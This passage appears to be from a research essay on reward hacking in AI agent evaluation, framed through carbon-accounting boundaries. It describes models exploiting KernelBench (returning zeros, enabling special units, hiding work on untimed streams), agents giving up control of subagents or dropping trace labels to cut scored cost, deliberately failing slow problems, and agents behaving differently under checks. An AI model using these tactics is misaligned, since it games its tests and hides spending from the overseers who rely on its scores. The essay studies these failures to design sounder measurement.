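The CANN Bench rule is stricter than a consolidation approach because it forbids relocation instead of counting what the agent relocates. It also penalizes legitimate programs that could run faster by using several streams. Gao and colleagues restrict the use of several streams because their evaluator can't yet detect every stream reliably. *SOL-ExecBench* bans it, and its developers accept the lost speed because they expect large AI calculations to gain little from extra streams.

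There is little evidence that the rule works. Gao and colleagues leave precompiled code to manual review and report no trial in which an agent tried to get around their defences.

### An agent scored on computing cost

A ban on delegation makes less sense for an agent whose job includes managing other agents. Suppose an agent fixes software bugs and loses a point for every dollar of computing cost, and that it fixes the same bugs whichever option it chooses. It can do all the work itself for $10, or read fewer files and spend $7. It can also start subagents or use an outside tool that another team pays for.

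*When to Use Subagents* (2026) shows why delegation can actually save money. Everything a language model has read adds to the cost of every later step. If each of 20 steps adds a page that the model must process again at every later step, it reprocesses 190 pages in all. Two subagents that take 10 steps each would reprocess 45 pages each, or 90 in all, plus whatever one has to pass to the other.

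According to *Total Cost of Agency* (2026), a leading model can cost 20 to 25 times as much as a small one per token, the unit of text providers charge for. In the example, a subagent using a small model costs $3 for its share of the work, one using a large model costs $9, and the outside tool costs the other team $12.

| Plan | Agent's own calls | Own calls and subagents it controls | Everything the agent starts |
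|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Works alone, reads fewer files | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Small-model subagent under its control | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Large-model subagent under its control | $2 | $11 | $11 |
| Same large-model subagent, left to run alone | $2 | $2 | $11 |
| Outside tool that another team pays for | $1 | $1 | $13 |

If only the agent's own calls count, it chooses the outside tool, which is the most expensive plan. It makes the same choice under a control test.

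The control test would fail even if the developer took the outside tool away. The agent could start the large-model subagent without keeping any way to stop or redirect it. The subagent would do the same work for the same $9, but the agent's score would include a cost of only $2 instead of $11. The agent would therefore improve its score by $9 by giving up the control it would need if the subagent went wrong. Armstrong's robot escaped its impact penalty in much the same way.

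The last column counts all work the agent started, including work by a subagent it no longer controls. Under this rule the agent picks the small-model subagent, the cheapest plan at $6. If delegation had been banned, it would have spent $7.

The unit of measurement also matters. The large model's $9 buys 450,000 tokens at $20 per million, while the small model's $3 buys 3 million tokens at $1 per million. A score that counted tokens would favour the large-model subagent, although it costs three times as much.

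Developers already have ways to trace who started an action. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes systems that link each call to the agent that made it. In *The Two-Ledger Model*, Acharya (2026) proposes a signed label that every agent passes on to whatever it calls, even if the system it calls belongs to another company.

Labels can get lost, and an agent might drop them on purpose. Acharya simulated missing labels with invented data. When the main tracing label was missing from every call, software that relied on other clues charged 4.4 percent of spending to the wrong job. In a harder case, with labels on 40 percent of calls and no business records to match, it mischarged 14.2 percent. A stricter matching rule can avoid such mistakes by leaving doubtful costs unassigned, but in one test this left 15.6 percent of spending unassigned. If nobody has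 to answer for unassigned costs, an agent can improve its score by making its spending hard to trace.

### Stating the size of what is left out

The draft Corporate Standard caps the emissions a company can exclude, so the company has to estimate what it omits. An AI developer could likewise require a list of every test or task an agent skipped, along with the agent's score with and without those items. This would expose an agent that skipped hard tests or withheld the rating link from angry customers. The estimate is usually easier than in carbon accounting because the developer can run the excluded items.

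For example, Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench problems whose correct answer is always zero, so a program can return zeros without calculating anything. GPT-5.5 had exploited this, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times on the three problems. Its average speedup on the remaining problems at that level was 0.85, so its programs were slower than the reference on average. Putting the three back would raise the average to about 0.98. They tested all 250 problems for the same fault and found no others, so they were not just removing results they disliked.

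Items can also drop out without anyone deciding to exclude them. The average speedup in *KernelBench-Verified* covers only the problems that a model solved. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the permitted numerical error tenfold, the share of the simplest problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. Its programs had been slow on many of the problems that dropped out. An agent trained on that average could therefore raise its score by failing the problems on which its programs are slow.

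*SOL-ExecBench* avoids this by scoring a failed problem as zero and keeping it in the average. Zhang and colleagues instead report the share of problems solved next to the speedup. This lets a careful reader notice the change but wouldn't discourage an agent trained only on the speedup.

This practice has the same weakness as cut-off criteria in life-cycle assessment, because nobody can state the size of an omission they haven't thought of. For example, the developers of the C compiler in SpecBench would not have listed the invalid programs missing from their tests.

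### Recalculating the baseline

A company that sells a depot also has to take the depot out of its base year, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's baseline. Suppose running tests accounts for $4 of the bug-fixing agent's original $10, and the company moves all testing to a shared server with its own budget. The agent's bill falls to $6, and it looks 40 percent more efficient unless the developer also lowers the baseline to $6.

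KernelBench had a mismatch of this kind. Recent Nvidia graphics processors have special units for multiplying matrices, which any user can turn on for the reference programs with one line of code. KernelBench left them off for the reference programs, but a model's program could turn them on. A model could therefore get credit for a large apparent speedup without improving anything else.

Zhang and colleagues also turned on the special units for the reference. On problems that chain several operations together, this lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it slightly more, to 0.85. Across all problems, the two corrections together lowered the average from 1.43 to 0.88. In a number format for which the reference uses the special units by default, the same model reached 1.63 on the chained problems, so it could make real improvements.

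Even a corrected baseline involves a choice. The reference programs are written in PyTorch, which has a faster mode that combines operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues left this mode off because it fails on some programs and because they wanted to repair the existing benchmark rather than replace it. They expect that turning it on would make the models look worse on the harder problems.

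Frequent updates to the reference also make results hard to compare over time. Gao and colleagues point out that an unchanged program may be twice as fast as last quarter's reference but only 1.4 times as fast as this quarter's. A developer can solve this by rerunning old programs against the new reference.

### Two scores for the same work

Companies report two figures for purchased electricity, which lets readers see when an improvement comes only from certificates. For the same reason, a developer can score an agent under both a narrow and a wide boundary. If work moves outside the narrow boundary, the narrow score should improve while the wide score stays the same or gets worse.

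*RealisticTritonBench* tests programs that run inside AI software, first by themselves and then installed in the full software, where it measures the quality and speed of the whole system. Five models attempted 31 tasks each. Their programs passed all the separate tests in 43 percent of attempts, but only 19 percent of attempts succeeded in the full system.

The gap doesn't show that the models cheated. In one case, a program rounded numbers slightly differently from the original. The difference was too small to fail a separate test, but it built up over many layers and thousands of steps until the AI model did worse at mathematics.

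The benchmark's developers also argue that timing the whole system prevents work from being hidden from the timer. A separate program sends a request and waits for the finished answer, so work on a second stream either delays the answer or leaves it wrong. This reasoning is convincing for that trick, but the paper only describes what such an attack would look like and doesn't report testing one.

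A wide measure also misses small changes. *RealisticTritonBench* allows the whole system to slow down by about 2 percent, to leave room for random variation. If a program accounts for 1 percent of the running time, it could take three times as long and still pass. The narrow test is better at finding that fault, so a developer needs both tests.

The second score can also measure a different resource. Zhang and colleagues found that 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct programs needed more memory than the reference, which a speed score would not show. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, the step count includes only the slowest of the subagents working in parallel, while the bill covers all of them. If four subagents take 10, 10, 10 and 12 steps, the step count is 12, but the bill covers 42 steps. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), replacing the most influential agents in a team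 raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points but also raised token use by 19 to 73 percent.

Having two scores helps only if somebody acts on the difference between them, because a developer who picks agents by the narrow score will get agents that do well on that score.

### Checking the parts against a total

A life-cycle assessor can compare product footprints with a country's total emissions. For computing costs, the provider's invoice can serve as the total. Under Acharya's proposal, a company logs each call its agents make and subtracts the combined cost from the invoice. After corrections for price changes, billing dates and idle capacity, the remainder is spending that nobody logged. If the logs account for $900 of a $1,000 invoice and the corrections for another $40, agents or employees spent the remaining $60 outside the approved channels.

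In Acharya's simulation, the method recovered hidden spending to within 0.24 percent of the bill. When 6.56 percent of the bill was hidden, it found 6.33 percent. The simulation used invented data with known errors planted in them, and nobody has yet tested the method in a real company. The method doesn't show which agent spent the missing money. It also can't find costs on somebody else's invoice, so it would miss the cost of the bug-fixing agent's outside tool unless both teams' bills were included.

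*SOL-ExecBench* uses physics for a similar check. A chip can't calculate or move data faster than its hardware allows, so every task has a minimum time:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

Suppose a task needs 6 trillion operations on a chip that can do 2,000 trillion a second, and moving the data takes less time than the computation. The task then takes at least 3 milliseconds. If a 9-millisecond program moves almost all its work to an untimed stream and its measured time drops to 0.1 milliseconds, the developers can tell that something is wrong, because the result is below the minimum, and investigate. But if the program moves only half of its work, the measured time is about 4.5 milliseconds, which an excellent program could plausibly achieve.

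The check can also raise false alarms. The minimum depends on the size of the data, not its values, so a program could beat it with a legitimate mathematical shortcut. Gao and colleagues use a similar limit and treat any faster result as a reason for review, since the limit may be wrong.

### Auditors and attackers

After Zhang and colleagues made their corrections, 453 programs still ran faster than the reference. They used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to check whether each one was legitimate. Both models flagged the same six programs as suspect. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were hacks and two used a standard optimization.

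All four programs changed the calculation itself rather than hiding work from the timer, so a better boundary around the timing wouldn't catch them. One was supposed to compare each prediction with its target but used the wrong targets. Its answer was still nearly right because it was an average over about a billion random entries. Another stopped multiplying a series of numbers once the product had rounded to zero. When the researchers removed the details of the test inputs from the prompt, the models wrote programs without these four faults.

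Four is probably an undercount. Another 42 programs were flagged by only one judge, and Zhang and colleagues describe eight of those as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the permitted error. The judges also weren't independent, since both models had written some of the programs under review. They did flag hacks in their own programs, but few investors would accept an emissions audit from a firm that had prepared some of the figures.

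Zhong and colleagues try to break a benchmark before anyone relies on it. One AI agent attacks the scoring program, a second repairs it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. This process cut the success rate of known exploits on one KernelBench task from 62 percent to zero. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, it cut the success rate of a stronger model's own attacks from 39 percent to 17 percent.

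The repairs also blocked honest work, so an auditor who looks only for cheating can make a score useless. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 percent. On KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the third agent with a single known solution to save time. The final scoring program rejected every honest attempt until they relaxed two of the defences.

Some tasks leave no evidence that an auditor could check. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

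### Where the analogy breaks

Emissions can all be added up in tonnes, so widening an emissions boundary rarely requires new weights. Some AI objectives can also use a common unit, such as dollars or seconds. But a coding agent may also delete files, use up memory or take up a colleague's time, and these effects have no common unit. A program that runs twice as fast but uses three times the memory may be worthwhile on one machine and fail to run on another. A developer who adds such effects to a score has to choose weights, and bad weights can do more harm than leaving the effects out.

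Agents can also search for gaps in rules much faster than companies can. When Zhong and colleagues stopped their KernelBench run after about 24 hours and 14 rounds of repairs, the attacking agent was still finding new exploits. GHG Protocol's current standard dates from 2004, and its replacement is due in 2028. An agent in training might need less than a day to exploit a rule that takes companies years to exploit, so developers would have to revise their rules far more often than GHG Protocol does.

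Developers can observe far more than carbon accountants can, because they can record every call an agent makes and keep every program it writes. They can also repeat a test under different conditions, whereas an accountant can't rerun a delivery firm's year without the contractor. Zhong and colleagues scored the same stored attacks against each version of their defences, so they could see exactly what each repair achieved.

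This advantage is greatest in testing and training. A deployed agent may send an email or change a customer's account, and rerunning the agent won't undo that. Agents may also behave differently when they expect a check, as DeepSeek v4 Pro did with its charts.

### The objection to wide boundaries

The best argument against counting more effects in an agent's objective is that it gives the agent a reason to control more things. In the causal diagrams that researchers use to study incentives, every newly counted effect that the agent can influence adds a path from its decisions to its score. An agent with access to a company's computers may be able to do a great deal about the effects it counts, whereas a cotton grower can do little about its customers' water heaters, even if its footprint includes them.

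Suppose the developer widens the bug-fixing agent's boundary to include the shared test server, which costs $20 a day. The agent's own tests account for $5 and other teams' tests for $15. The agent can save at most $5 by improving its own tests, but it can save up to $15 by cancelling other teams' tests, which it had no reason to do under the narrow boundary.

The agent also gets the blame for costs it didn't cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common way to share out credit and blame, which compares the actual result with the result if a default agent had taken this one's place:

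$$\text{credit} = J_{\text{actual}} - J_{\text{default}},$$

where $J_{\text{actual}}$ is the whole group's score with the agent and $J_{\text{default}}$ is its score with the default agent instead. If the default agent runs no tests, the server would cost $15 without the bug-fixing agent and costs $20 with it, so the agent is responsible for $5.

That charge is fairer, but it doesn't change the agent's incentive. If the agent cancels the other teams' tests, the server costs $5, $10 less than with the default, so the agent earns a $10 credit. The second term in the formula doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it can't change which action scores best.

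The formula can also leave no agent responsible for a cost. If two agents each order the same $8 update and the server runs it once, removing either agent alone saves nothing, so under it neither is responsible for the $8.

A path-specific objective would score the agent as if the other teams ran their usual tests, which could remove its incentive to cancel those tests. But the agent would then ignore any real effect it had on those teams, good or bad.

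The objection is strong against a boundary that includes everything an agent can affect, but much weaker against one that includes only what the agent starts, such as its own calls, its subagents and its share of the test server. Under the narrower boundary, work the agent hands over still counts against its score, and it gains nothing by cancelling other people's work. It could still harm other teams without losing points, for example by slowing the server down, so the developer would have to monitor the server's total bill and the other teams' results without adding them to the score. That separation is hard to maintain, because if the developer keeps the agents whose servers have low bills and discards the rest, the total bill becomes part of the objective.
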